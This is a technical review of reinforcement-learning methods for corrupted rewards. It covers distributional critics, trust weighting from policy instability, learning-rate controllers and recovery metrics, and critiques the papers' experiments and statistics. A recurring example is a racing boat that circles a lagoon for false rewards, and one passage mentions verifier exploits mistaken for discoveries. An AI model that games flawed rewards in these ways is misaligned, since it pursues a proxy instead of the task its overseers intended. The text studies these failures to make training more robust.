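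The method recovers the true reward only if the correct level is the most common observation for each state and action. With ten levels, the correct one could appear just 20 percent of the time, as long as every other level appeared less often. The proof also requires unlimited observations of each state and action, a network flexible enough to represent the probabilities, and intervals that match those of the corruption. Chen and colleagues assume that errors depend only on the true reward, but taking the most common level could also work if error rates varied from state to state, as long as the correct level remained the most common everywhere.

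When the agent does not know the number of intervals, it trains several networks, each with a different number, and looks for the point where the prediction loss stops rising. Wide intervals merge different errors, which makes the observed level easier to predict and keeps the loss low. The loss rises as the intervals get narrower, then levels off once they match the corruption. The agent estimates the range of rewards from the latest 20 rounds of training. Using all past data reduced the HalfCheetah score from 2,698 to 1,668 even with clean rewards, because poor early rewards kept the estimated maximum too low.

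Early in training, a network can predict well while ignoring rare good rewards, but the agent needs them to improve. Chen and colleagues therefore penalize predictions more heavily the further they are from the observed level. This raised the average score on the corrupted HalfCheetah tests from 852 to 2,127.

The main experiments used the four MuJoCo tasks with 6, 10 or 16 reward levels and moved 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of rewards to wrong levels. Each result is an average of 50 runs. The scores below are for ten levels with half of the rewards corrupted. Reacher's scores are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

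| Agent | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 2,188 | 948 | 1,464 | −42.4 |
| Reward estimation | 2,104 | 1,166 | 1,727 | −77.8 |
| Confusion matrix, known | 2,632 | 763 | 884 | −19.0 |
| Distributional critic, known intervals | 2,687 | 2,279 | 2,238 | −5.4 |
| Distributional critic, estimated intervals | 2,664 | 2,259 | 2,170 | −20.5 |
| Ordinary PPO, clean rewards | 2,123 | 2,621 | 2,222 | −4.9 |

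The critic with known intervals came first or within 5 percent of first in 44 of the 48 combinations of task, level count and corruption rate, compared with 11 for the best older method. The matrix method, given the known matrix, did worse than ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses only the observed reward, whereas a critic can combine observations from similar states and actions. Their comparison may understate how well the matrix method performs, because they left its scaling constant at 1 in these tasks.

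The critic assumes that the correct reward level is the most common one, and it failed where that assumption was weakest. With 70 percent of rewards corrupted, its HalfCheetah score was 2,250 for 16 levels but −3 for six. With six levels, the correct one appears 30 percent of the time and the five wrong ones share the other 70 percent, so one wrong level can easily exceed 30 percent if the errors are uneven. With 16 levels, the 70 percent is spread over 15 wrong levels, so the correct one usually remains the most common. Chen and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to errors being less even when there are few levels.

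All of these errors were random, and the critic would not notice a reward that is always wrong. Here is how the three methods would value the boat's options with unlimited data:

| | Fast racing | Slow racing | Lagoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Reward estimation | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Confusion matrix, known racing errors | 10 | 5 | 16.7 |
| Distributional reward critic | 10 | 5 | 10 |

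The critic would give its chosen level a probability of 0.6 for each racing option and 1.0 for the lagoon. An engineer who used this probability as a trust weight would give the most trust to the only reward that is always false. Because the network generalizes between similar states, sound rewards nearby might hide an isolated false one at first. But an agent drawn to the false reward would visit that state more often, so the network would eventually learn the false reward.

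### Errors of any size

Recent theoretical work allows errors that are much less regular. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), the agent randomly receives either the true reward or one chosen by an adversary at each step, and the adversary can pick any value. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) studies the same kind of corruption when the agent only estimates the value of a fixed policy. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets the adversary falsify some of the agent's observations of the next state.

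A plain average fails under these conditions. If one reward in 100 is falsely reported as a million, the action's average reward rises by about 10,000. The median would hardly change, but a rule that ignores extreme values can also discard a rare large reward that is genuine. All three papers allow genuine rewards to be very large occasionally, and *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* notes that this makes it significantly harder to tell clean data from corrupted data.

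The coin flip that decides whether the adversary controls a step doesn't depend on the agent's state. If the adversary controls 10 percent of steps, about 90 percent of the rewards in every state are genuine, so repeated visits give the agent genuine rewards to compare with the false ones. This assumption excludes the lagoon, where every reward is false.

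## Experiments with agents that judge rewards by their own learning

The false rewards in the lagoon are more consistent than the rewards on the course, so an agent that examines only its rewards has no reason to doubt them. Zhang and colleagues instead look for evidence in the agent's own learning. Their Monitor-Trust-Regulator framework bases a trust weight on the assumption that misleading rewards make the policy unstable.

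### From policy changes to trust

The monitor tracks the policy's behavior over the last 50 updates in the states the agent visits. It can summarize this behavior in three numbers, called descriptors. Policy drift is how much the action probabilities change between updates, and action consensus is how consistently the policy favors the same action. Entropy variance is how much the policy's entropy fluctuates. Entropy is high when many actions are about equally likely and low when one dominates.

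The trust estimator uses these descriptors to sort experiences into two groups. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of two bell-shaped clusters and estimates the center, spread and share of each. One cluster counts as "stable", and an experience's trust weight is the probability that it belongs there. For an experience with descriptors $d$,

$$w = \frac{p_s N_s(d)}{p_s N_s(d) + p_u N_u(d)}$$

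where $p_s$ and $p_u$ are the shares of the stable and unstable clusters, and $N_s(d)$ and $N_u(d)$ are the heights of their bell curves at $d$. Suppose drift is the only descriptor and the clusters have equal shares, centers at 0.01 and 0.03, and standard deviations of 0.005. An experience with a drift of 0.018 then has a trust weight of 0.83, and one with a drift of 0.022 has a weight of 0.17.

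The agent refits the mixture every 1,000 environment steps. Zhang and colleagues found that trust became noisy when the agent refit too often and lagged behind changes in the rewards when the agent refit too rarely.

The regulator multiplies each experience's PPO loss by its trust weight. Weighting only the policy's loss gave the steadiest results. When Zhang and colleagues also weighted the loss of the value network, which estimates expected returns, training became unstable. They report that training took about 4.2 percent longer with the regulator.

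Giving one experience a low weight does not remove its reward from the advantage estimates of earlier experiences. PPO usually estimates an action's advantage from later rewards, whose influence shrinks by about 6 percent per step. A false reward ten steps after an action therefore still contributes 54 percent of its size to that action's advantage. Nothing reduces this effect if the agent fully trusts the earlier experience.

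### Three trust curves

Zhang and colleagues recorded average trust in three tests on HalfCheetah.

| What happened to the rewards | When | Reported trust | Average observed reward when the true reward is $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number between −1 and 1 replaced 30% of them | Middle 40% of training | Fell, leveled off above zero, then rose gradually | $0.7r$ |
| Each gained random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 | Whole run | Formed gradually and settled at a moderate to high level | $r$ |
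| Each had its sign reversed | First 30% of training | Low at first, then rose | $-r$ |

They call the first pattern calibrated skepticism and the second "calibrated acceptance". They conclude from the contrast that the agent can tell systematically misleading rewards from merely noisy ones.

The first two tests cannot support this conclusion, because neither uses systematically misleading rewards. At worst they shrink the average reward, which slows learning but does not misdirect it. The two tests also add similar amounts of noise. Random replacement gives the observed reward a variance of $0.1 + 0.21r^2$, where $r$ is the true reward. An agent that scores 800 over HalfCheetah's 1,000-step episodes earns 0.8 per step on average, and at that reward the standard deviation is 0.48, close to the 0.5 in the noise test.

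Trust may have behaved differently because the random replacements began after the policy had learned from correct rewards for a while, whereas the noise was there from the start. An experimenter could check this by adding the same noise only in the middle of training. If trust fell then too, the agent would be reacting to a change in its rewards rather than to false rewards.

### What calibration would require

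Zhang and colleagues report no calibration statistic for these curves, but the design of each test determines what calibrated trust would be. In the replacement test, it would be 1 before the corruption, 0.7 during it and 1 afterward. In the reversal test, it would be close to 0 during the corruption and 1 afterward, so trust that settled well above 0 during the corruption would be miscalibrated.

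Whether trust should be lower in the noise test or the replacement test depends on how large an error still counts as correct. With a true reward of 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.5, about 68 percent of the noisy rewards are correct, compared with about 80 percent of the rewards in the corrupted phase of the replacement test. Trust should then be lower under noise, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues present as calibrated. With a tolerance of 1, the shares are 95 and 88 percent, so trust should be higher under noise.

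Discrimination between false and sound rewards is also a problem. During the corrupted phase, rewards are replaced at random, so descriptors of past policy behavior carry no information about whether the next reward will be false, and their AUROC within that phase should be about 0.5. The AUROC for the whole run could still be high. If trust were 0.9 in the clean phases and 0.5 in the corrupted one, it would be 0.84, even though the agent could not distinguish false rewards from sound ones within the corrupted phase.

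Under Adam, lower trust also slows learning only temporarily. In the earlier calculation, the step size was almost back to normal about 5,000 gradient steps after trust fell. Under common PPO settings, the agent takes 320 gradient steps for every 2,048 environment steps, so the recovery takes about 32,000 environment steps, compared with a corrupted phase of 120,000 in a 300,000-step run.

### What the refitted mixture builds in

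Refitting the mixture makes it unlikely that trust will collapse to zero, whatever the rewards are like, because the model only compares experiences with one another. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider it a strength that trust did not collapse. If false rewards doubled every drift value in the example above, the refitted clusters would move to 0.02 and 0.06 and become twice as wide. An experience whose drift rose from 0.018 to 0.036 would keep its trust weight of 0.83. Under the original mixture, its weight would drop to about three in a million.

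Once the mixture model has converged, the average trust over the data it was fitted to equals the estimated share of the stable cluster. Average trust can still fall, for example if drift rises much more in some states than in others, so the curve reflects some changes in learning. But it reaches zero only if the stable cluster disappears, and the level at which it settles is a poor measure of how many rewards are correct. A better test would fit the mixture model to a clean run, keep it fixed, and then corrupt every reward.

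The rise in trust after the corruption may also be due to the learning rate, which falls steadily to zero over the run. Zhang and colleagues measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, which shrinks roughly with the square of the step size. Between the middle of the corrupted phase and the middle of the final phase, the learning rate falls from 50 to 15 percent of its starting value, which by itself would cut drift by about 90 percent. To the extent that the mixture compares older updates with newer ones, this would raise trust even if the false rewards continued. The falling learning rate cannot explain the earlier drop in trust, since its effect would be to raise trust.

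The 50-update window may also make the rise gradual. If an "update" is one full round of 2,048 steps, the window covers about 102,000 steps, more than the 90,000 in the final phase of a 300,000-step run. If an update is a single gradient step, the window covers less than a sixth of one round. A run with corruption throughout would show how much of the rise comes from the return of sound rewards.

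### Reversed rewards and their mirror image

The reversal test uses systematically misleading rewards, but the mirrored-world argument still applies to it. In the experiment, the true reward is $r$, and the agent observes $-r$ for the first 30 percent of training and $r$ afterward. In the mirrored world, the true reward is $-r$, so the early rewards are correct and the later ones are reversed, but the agent observes the same numbers. Its trust would therefore start low and rise in both worlds, although in the mirrored world it would be learning to trust false rewards rather than recovering from them.

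In HalfCheetah, the standard reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for large actions. Reversing it rewards the robot for running backward with vigorous movements, which is also a consistent task that a policy can settle into. If the agent learns to run backward, its policy will have to change sharply when the correct rewards return. By the logic of the method, the agent's trust should then fall even though the rewards are now correct.

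Zhang and colleagues report a steady rise in trust instead, but trust also rose gradually in the noise test, which had no reversed rewards. New agents change their policies quickly while they learn the basics, and this alone could keep trust low early in training. Ruling that out would require a run with correct rewards from the beginning.

Their own description of the problem suggests why instability is a poor sign of systematic error. They contrast a random world, where feedback has high variance but no bias, with consistently false feedback, which has low variance. A monitor that checks for unstable learning is more likely to react to the random world.

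### Did the agent earn more?

The return experiments trained each agent for 300,000 steps, with five runs per result. The trust-weighted agent did better under both kinds of corruption on HalfCheetah.

| Corruption | Agent | Mean return | Standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | PPO | 804.6 | 136.6 | 383.1 |
| Uniform | Trust from policy drift only | 836.5 | 77.6 | 710.7 |
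| Uniform | Trust from drift and entropy variance | 854.4 | 103.3 | 633.5 |
| State-dependent | PPO | 1,054.0 | 181.6 | – |
| State-dependent | Trust-weighted PPO | 1,914.3 | 158.4 | – |

Under uniform corruption, the gain of 50 points is smaller than either agent's standard deviation. If the standard deviations describe the spread between five independent runs of each agent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is about −129 to 229. An experimenter would need about 90 runs of each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of this size.

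The standard deviations may not describe this spread, because Zhang and colleagues present the same numbers once as the spread between runs at the final evaluation and once as statistics over the last ten evaluations. They also don't define "worst case". PPO's worst case is 3.1 standard deviations below its mean, but a value can be at most two standard deviations from the mean in a set of five, and at most three in a set of ten. The worst case therefore probably comes from a larger set, such as all the individual evaluations, where a single bad evaluation determines the result.

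The trust-weighted agent's main result is identical to the row for drift and entropy variance, so action consensus apparently played no part in it. Zhang and colleagues say that entropy variance adds stability, but in their figures adding it increased the standard deviation and lowered the worst case by 77 points, while raising the mean by 18.

The state-dependent test provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues replaced rewards in only one region of states, again with probability 0.3, so descriptors of how the policy behaves in each state could help to find the false rewards. This error can also mislead an agent, because if the random replacements average zero, a true reward of 3 inside the region averages 2.1, less than an uncorrupted reward of 2.5 outside it. The gain of 860 points is too large to dismiss as chance if the standard deviations describe the spread between runs.

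Even so, the cause of the gain is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues do not report how either agent performed when all rewards were correct. Giving less weight to experiences where the policy is unsteady might improve PPO on HalfCheetah even then, because large, unsteady updates can harm it on their own. Another useful control would be to shuffle the trust weights among the experiences in each batch. If the shuffled weights worked as well, the gain could not come from finding false rewards.

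Zhang and colleagues also tested Walker2d and a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. They report higher mean and worst-case returns on Walker2d and a higher average on the pushing task, but give no figures for either.

The corruption in these tests may be less random than it seems. For the return experiments, Zhang and colleagues drew replacement rewards from the range seen in clean training, not from −1 to 1. If that range has a midpoint of 2, the average observed reward is $0.7r + 0.6$. The extra 0.6 per step doesn't change what HalfCheetah should learn, because all its episodes have the same length. But a Walker2d episode ends when the robot falls, so the extra reward raises the value of staying upright relative to moving fast.

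Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. They do not claim that their version of the framework is the best, or that it would work against an adversary who can make the agent's learning look normal. They leave open the question of when such internal signals are informative enough. As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication or public code for the method.

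### A theorem about learning that looks unstable

A follow-up by the same group tries to put the approach on a theoretical footing. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Can Converge Stably to the Wrong Belief under Latent Reliability*, use a single trust value for all experiences and base it on how much the agent's parameters have been changing. Over the last $W$ updates, the average squared change is

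$$S_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=0}^{W-1}\lVert\theta_{t-k}-\theta_{t-k-1}\rVert^2$$

Their theorem assumes that feedback stays sound or false for long stretches, that the two kinds produce different average gradients, that update steps are small, and that gradients have limited variance. Under these conditions, they claim, $S_t$ has a different distribution for sound and false feedback, so an agent can learn which kind it is receiving.

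An example from the same paper contradicts this. A learner is trying to find the correct value of one parameter, say 10, but its gradient always contains an error of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves away from 10 in steps of 0.2, 0.18 and so on, until it settles at 8. Zhang and colleagues use the example to show that learning can settle on the wrong answer while looking successful. But once the learner has settled at 8, $S_t$ is zero, just as it would be at 10 with correct feedback. If someone then corrects the feedback, the learner returns to 10 in steps of the same sizes, so $S_t$ rises by the same amount when the error ends as when it began.

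Noise changes the picture, but in an unhelpful way. If the gradient has mean $F$ and variance $v$, the average squared step is

$$\eta^2\left(\lVert F\rVert^2 + v\right)$$

where η is the learning rate. The theorem's limit for $S_t$ leaves out $v$, which is all that remains once the learner has settled. Random replacement increases $v$, while a constant error does not. The statistic can therefore detect noise that would largely average out and miss an error that would not.

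A small bandit example in the follow-up has a similar weakness. The better of two arms changes rarely in some periods and often in others. When changes are frequent, trust falls, which lowers the learning rate. But frequent changes do not make the rewards false, and an agent would need to learn faster to keep up.

Zhang and colleagues report that in a constructed test with slowly drifting feedback, short windows of data could not distinguish sound from biased feedback, but features of the whole learning history did so with an AUROC of about 0.85. They also report that a trust-weighted agent's return recovered to nearly its clean level after corruption, while ordinary PPO's did not. The January paper had shown recovery only in trust, not in return.

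*Stable but Wrong*, another version of the follow-up, offers evidence against treating stable learning as a sign that rewards are correct. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary PPO on Hopper with correct rewards for a million steps, reaching an average return of 3,193. They then subtracted 1 from every reward. After 250,000 to a million more steps, the true return had fallen to between 1,862 and 2,250, although the policy kept updating and training showed no numerical breakdown. The constant error was harmful because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and subtracting 1 cancels the standard reward's bonus of 1 for each step the robot stays up.

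They also reversed the sign of advantages at random. If the probability of a reversal is $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times its true value, so it keeps its sign at 0.3, is zero at 0.5 and has the opposite sign at 0.7. The serious damage began at 0.5. After a million steps, Hopper's return had fallen by 21 percent at 0.3, 84 percent at 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.7. Walker2d's return rose by 15 percent at 0.3 but fell by 44 percent at 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.7.

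This version of the paper concludes that stable learning cannot establish that an agent has learned the right thing, and it uses outside evidence instead. In a simulated search for good materials, a model had wrongly ranked one region above a better one in 19 runs. Ten extra correct observations from random locations corrected none of the rankings, but five from around the better region corrected all 19. The experimenters had to know which judgment to test, and they say they have no general method for finding unknown errors.

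### Other ways to adjust the updates

Other researchers have proposed different ways to protect policy-gradient learning. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) also relies on signs of instability, but uses them to change the learning rate. Its agent achieved a higher final return than ordinary PPO from 13 of 23 starting points. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) corrects an evaluator's noisy rewards within PPO, using the evaluator's errors rather than whether the agent's policy looks settled. With enough data, the average corrected reward approaches the true one if the evaluator separates good results from bad ones well enough.

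Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, weights each experience by its advantage and by how surprising the action was. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the action's probability under the current policy. The weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\chi}}, \qquad \chi = -A\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

An action with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.99 if its advantage is 1 and 0.01 if its advantage is −1. For an action with a probability of 0.9, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47. The agent therefore learns almost fully from rare successes and largely ignores rare failures.

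Osband argues that rare failures often come from outdated or faulty copies of the agent that collect its data. The current policy already avoids these actions, so training on the failures improves it little and can add a lot of noise. He also proves that a weight based only on an action's probability cannot suppress rare failures without suppressing rare successes. Trust based on policy descriptors may be limited in the same way, because the descriptors treat a reward and a penalty in the same state alike.

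Osband tested the method on a small language-like task in which a neural network reads ten binary tokens and outputs them in reverse order. When 1 percent of the rewards were replaced with coin flips, the method averaged substantially fewer errors over 30 runs than PPO and two other methods. This corruption is random and much rarer than the 30 percent in Zhang and colleagues' tests. He has published the code.

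Because the method gives rare successes a large weight, it could reinforce systematic errors in the reward. Osband warns of "false delight", in which a verifier's mistake or an exploited reward looks like a discovery. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of writing a particular wrong answer containing "therefore", and the verifier accepts it. With an advantage of 1, the false reward gets a weight of 0.99. If a better verifier rejected the same answer while it was still rare, giving it an advantage of −1, the correction would get a weight of 0.01.

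## How recovery after corruption is measured

An agent's true return, its trust in the rewards and its internal beliefs can each recover after a period of false rewards, and each needs its own standard of comparison.

### What recovers, and compared with what

An experimenter can measure recovery by comparing the agent's true return with its best return before the corruption, or with the return from a clean run, in which the same agent trains on the same schedule with correct rewards throughout. Most agents are still improving when the corruption starts, so their earlier best is easier to match than the clean run's return.

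Trust has to match the share of rewards that are now correct. If 5 percent are still false after the main fault ends, trust should settle at 0.95, even if 1 was the correct level before.

Internal beliefs can stay wrong while true return recovers completely. Suppose the racing boat estimates the value of each option only by trying it, and always chooses the option with the highest estimate. It values the lagoon at 10 and racing at 7. Once the game stops paying for circling, the lagoon's estimate falls with every lap. When it drops just below 7, the boat goes back to racing and stops learning about the lagoon. Its return has fully recovered, but it still values the lagoon at almost 7 instead of 0. If the course later becomes harder and racing is worth only 5, the boat will go back to circling.

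Two measures describe how far an agent falls. Zhang, Su and Li define them from the highest return before the corruption, $G_{\text{peak}}$, and the lowest return during it, $G_{\min}$:

$$\text{collapse depth} = G_{\text{peak}} - G_{\min}, \qquad \text{collapse ratio} = \frac{G_{\text{peak}} - G_{\min}}{G_{\text{peak}}}$$

Two more describe the way back. The time to regain a set level is the amount of training between the end of the corruption and the point where the return reaches that level. The accumulated shortfall adds up the gap to the clean run over all evaluations $k$ from the start of the corruption:

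$$S = \sum_k \left(G^{\text{clean}}_k - G_k\right)$$

In the invented example below, the rewards are false between steps 300,000 and 500,000. The paused run stops learning during that time and then continues as the clean run would have.

| Training step | Corrupted run | Paused run | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 400,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 500,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
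| 600,000 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,550 |
| 700,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,650 |
| 800,000 | 1,200 | 1,550 | 1,700 |

The corrupted run has a collapse depth of 600 and a collapse ratio of 0.6. It regains its old peak 200,000 steps after the corruption ends, so an experimenter who used that peak as the reference would report full recovery, even though the run still trails the clean run by 650 at that point. Its accumulated shortfall over the last five evaluations is 3,600. The paused run learned nothing false but still has a shortfall of 1,350, so lost training time accounts for 1,350 of the corrupted run's shortfall and the false rewards account for the other 2,250.

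Collapse depth and ratio both depend on extreme values, so noisy evaluations can make a stable agent appear to collapse. Suppose an agent's skill never changes, and its evaluation scores are normally distributed around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The best of ten evaluations before the corruption averages about 1,154, and the worst of ten during it about 846, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.27. Noise can also distort the time to regain a level, because one lucky evaluation can reach that level. Requiring the agent to stay above it for several evaluations helps.

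The ratio fails when returns are negative or close to zero. On the robot-arm task Reacher, a fall from −4.9 to −42.4 has a depth of 37.5 and a ratio of about −7.7, which is lower than the ratio of 0 for no collapse. Adding 50 points to every episode would leave the agent's behavior the same but change the ratio to 0.83. A better scale divides the gap to the clean run by the clean run's lead over a random policy. Adding a constant to all returns does not change the result, but the result becomes unstable if the clean run has barely learned anything.

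### An agent that doubts its own learning

Zhang, Su and Li designed their self-doubt method specifically for recovery. It gives PPO one trust value τ for the whole learning process, based on temporal-difference errors. Such an error is the difference between what the value network predicted and what the agent found one step later:

$$\delta_t = \tilde r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The agent computes the variance $x_t$ of recent errors and keeps a moving average $\bar x_t$ of that variance. Trust then changes as follows:

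$$\tau_t = \begin{cases}\min(1,\ \tau_{t-1} + \eta_{\text{up}}) & \text{if } x_t < \bar x_t\\ \max(0,\ \tau_{t-1} - \eta_{\text{down}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Trust falls faster than it rises because $\eta_{\text{down}}$ is larger than $\eta_{\text{up}}$. Trust scales the learning rate, though Zhang, Su and Li do not specify the function. When trust is below a certain level, a safety rule also keeps the learning rate from exceeding its normal value. Unlike a constant trust weight, a lower learning rate does not cancel out under Adam.

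The asymmetry can lower trust even when learning is going well. With steps of 0.01 up and 0.05 down, ten bad updates lower trust from 1 to 0.5, and it takes fifty good ones to restore it. If the variance fluctuates around a steady level and is below its average half the time, trust falls by an average of 0.02 per update and would drop from 1 to nearly 0 in about 50 updates, even without corruption. To hold its trust steady, the agent would need below-average variance in five updates out of six.

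For the March 2026 version of the paper, Zhang, Su and Li trained one PPO agent and chose 23 checkpoints (saved copies of the agent) from moments when its evaluation return was high. They continued training from each checkpoint while reversing the sign of each advantage with a set probability. They then stopped the reversals and compared how ordinary PPO and PPO with the controller recovered.

The controller in these experiments uses a different signal from the one that defines the method. Instead of the variance of temporal-difference errors, it tracks the relative change in return from one update to the next:

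$$g_t = \frac{R_t - R_{t-1}}{|R_{t-1}| + \varepsilon}$$

Here $R_t$ is the return at update $t$, and ε is a small constant. When the return drops by more than a threshold, the controller cuts the learning rate by 15 percent, so three such drops reduce it to about 61 percent of its original value.

This signal works only because the experiment perturbs advantages and leaves rewards alone, so the controller can use the true return, which is unavailable to an agent with corrupted rewards. If Zhang, Su and Li had reversed the rewards instead, the observed return would have risen as the policy got worse at the task, and nothing would have triggered the controller to slow down. The original signal would also have suited this test poorly, because reversing advantages does not change the rewards or value predictions and so affects temporal-difference errors only after the policy has changed.

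Zhang, Su and Li report how often the controller beat ordinary PPO, grouped by collapse ratio.

| Collapse | Ratio | Checkpoints | Wins on final return | Wins on recovery efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Below 0.3 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Severe | 0.5 or more | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All | | 23 | 13 | 12 |

Chance could easily explain these totals. If every comparison were a fair coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 10 would occur 68 percent of the time. A split of 12 to 11 is as even as 23 comparisons allow, so its two-sided p-value is 1. The controller would have needed 17 wins for a p-value below 0.05. These calculations also overstate the evidence because they treat the 23 checkpoints as independent, although all of them come from the same training run.

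Zhang, Su and Li report the clearest benefit after moderate collapses, where the controller won 6 of 8 comparisons on recovery efficiency, a measure they do not define. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 29 percent of the time. They also report that deeper collapses went with larger improvements, but the correlations are only 0.19 and 0.29. With 23 independent points, a correlation would need to reach about 0.41 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

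Zhang, Su and Li use checkpoint 23 to illustrate the controller recovering earlier than PPO, but later cite it as a collapse from which training did not recover in the time available. Both statements can be true if the return began to climb but never got back to a useful level. Defining recovery as reaching a stated target level would have made this clear.

The choice of checkpoints may also exaggerate the collapses. A checkpoint with an unusually high evaluation was probably partly lucky, so later evaluations would tend to be lower even without any perturbation. This alone may explain some of the 11 mild collapses, and continuing each checkpoint without reversed advantages would show how many. Recovery could also be compared with reloading the saved checkpoint once the return collapses, which restores the old policy at once. An engineer with access to the true return, which the controller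 has here, has little reason to wait for a gradual recovery unless it produces a better policy.

In the abstract, Zhang, Su and Li claim higher average returns and far fewer late failures under reward corruption. But they did not corrupt rewards in their experiments, and they report win counts instead of average returns. They compared the controller with a fixed reduction in the learning rate, but only from three checkpoints. They describe the controller as more consistent without giving figures.

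### False labels and a confident classifier

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim in their January paper on calibrated skepticism, that performance can recover while beliefs remain damaged. They base it on a supervised experiment, in which a network learns from labeled examples instead of rewards. They trained a small digit classifier for 20,000 steps. During the first 6,000, every 3 was labeled 8 and every 5 was labeled 6. All later labels were correct, and accuracy on correctly labeled test data rose to about 98 percent.

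To look at the network's beliefs, they measured the entropy of its predictions:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to digit $i$. Entropy is 2.30 when all ten digits are equally likely and 0 when the network is certain. It fell quickly while the labels were false and stayed low after they were corrected. Zhang and colleagues call this "epistemic lock-in" and interpret it as a lasting effect of the early labels.

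But a good classifier should also have low entropy. A network that gives the right digit a probability of 0.98 and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.14. With correct labels from the start, entropy should begin near 2.30, fall quickly and stay low, much like the curve in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues do not show a run with correct labels throughout, so the low entropy at the end is not enough to tell whether the network is damaged.

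The AUROC of 0.81 has the same problem. It measures how well entropy separates the 6,000 steps with false labels from the 14,000 with correct ones, but the false labels all came early in training. If entropy fell at every step of a clean run, every early step would have higher entropy than every late one, and the AUROC for the same split would be 1. A clean run might therefore match or exceed 0.81.

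The recovered accuracy also limits how much of the original error can remain. If the ten digits are equally common, 3s and 5s make up a fifth of the test set. Even if all the remaining errors, 2 percent of the test set, were on those two digits, the network would still classify nine in ten of them correctly, so it has unlearned most of what it learned from the false labels.

The network could still have some hidden damage. For example, it might give an unclear 3 too high a probability of being an 8. Comparing its predictions for 3s and 5s with those of a clean network would test this directly. Averaging the entropy over all ten digits is a poor test because eight of them never had a false label.

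### Early experience can leave lasting marks

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence of lasting damage because it compares its networks with one trained on clean data. Igl and colleagues trained image classifiers for 2,500 epochs, or passes through the data, and altered the data only during the first 1,000. One network began with fixed wrong labels, which they gradually corrected. Another received new random wrong labels each epoch, with a growing share of correct ones. A third had only correct labels but started with a small part of the dataset.

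All three networks ended with almost the same accuracy on the training images as the clean network, but they were considerably less accurate on new images, even after 1,500 epochs of clean training. An experimenter who checked only the training images would have concluded that the networks had recovered. The third network's labels were all correct, so false information is not necessary for this kind of damage.

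Igl and colleagues then trained fresh networks to copy the damaged networks' answers on the training images, without using the true labels. The fresh networks were as accurate on new images as networks given clean training. The damaged networks' answers on the training images were good enough to teach from, so the problem lay in the internal features behind those answers.

Another experiment, by Igl and colleagues, suggests how the damage happens. They trained networks first on partly altered data and then on clean data, and measured how useful the features from the first phase were for the real task. Features that supported about 30 percent accuracy did little harm later, while those that supported about 60 percent markedly reduced final performance. They attribute this to networks discarding useless features but continuing to build on mediocre ones. If this carries over to rewards, a mostly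 correct reward could do more lasting damage than a completely nonsensical one, though no experiment here tested that.

Igl and colleagues also applied the copying method to reinforcement learning, periodically replacing a PPO agent's network with a fresh copy. This improved average performance on unseen levels across a set of video games. In one game, Climber, performance improved on unseen levels but not on the training levels. An agent can therefore recover its usual training return and still perform worse in new situations.

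Early experience can also stop an agent from learning at all. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. They let one agent collect 100 steps of experience, updated it 100,000 times on that data, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps, even though its rewards were correct throughout.

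In a second test, Nikishin and colleagues checked whether a lack of good data explained the failure. They took an agent that performed poorly because it made nine updates per step and gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same settings. The new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, which showed that the failing agent had collected the data it needed but could no longer learn from it.

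One remedy is to reset some or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. For soft actor-critic, resetting raised the interquartile mean return, which averages the middle half of the scores, from 501 to 656 across a set of control tasks. The 95 percent intervals, 389 to 609 and 549 to 753, overlap. For a related algorithm that learns from images, the interquartile mean rose from 569 to 762, and the intervals did not overlap.

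Resets are riskier after reward corruption. Nikishin and colleagues found that an agent recovers quickly from a reset because its replay buffer still holds its past experience, and that emptying the buffer at each reset badly hurt performance. But if the buffer contains false rewards, the reset agent will learn them again. An engineer would first have to remove or correct the affected experience, which requires knowing when the corruption began and ended. PPO normally discards old experience, so a full reset of a PPO agent avoids this problem but erases nearly everything the agent has learned.

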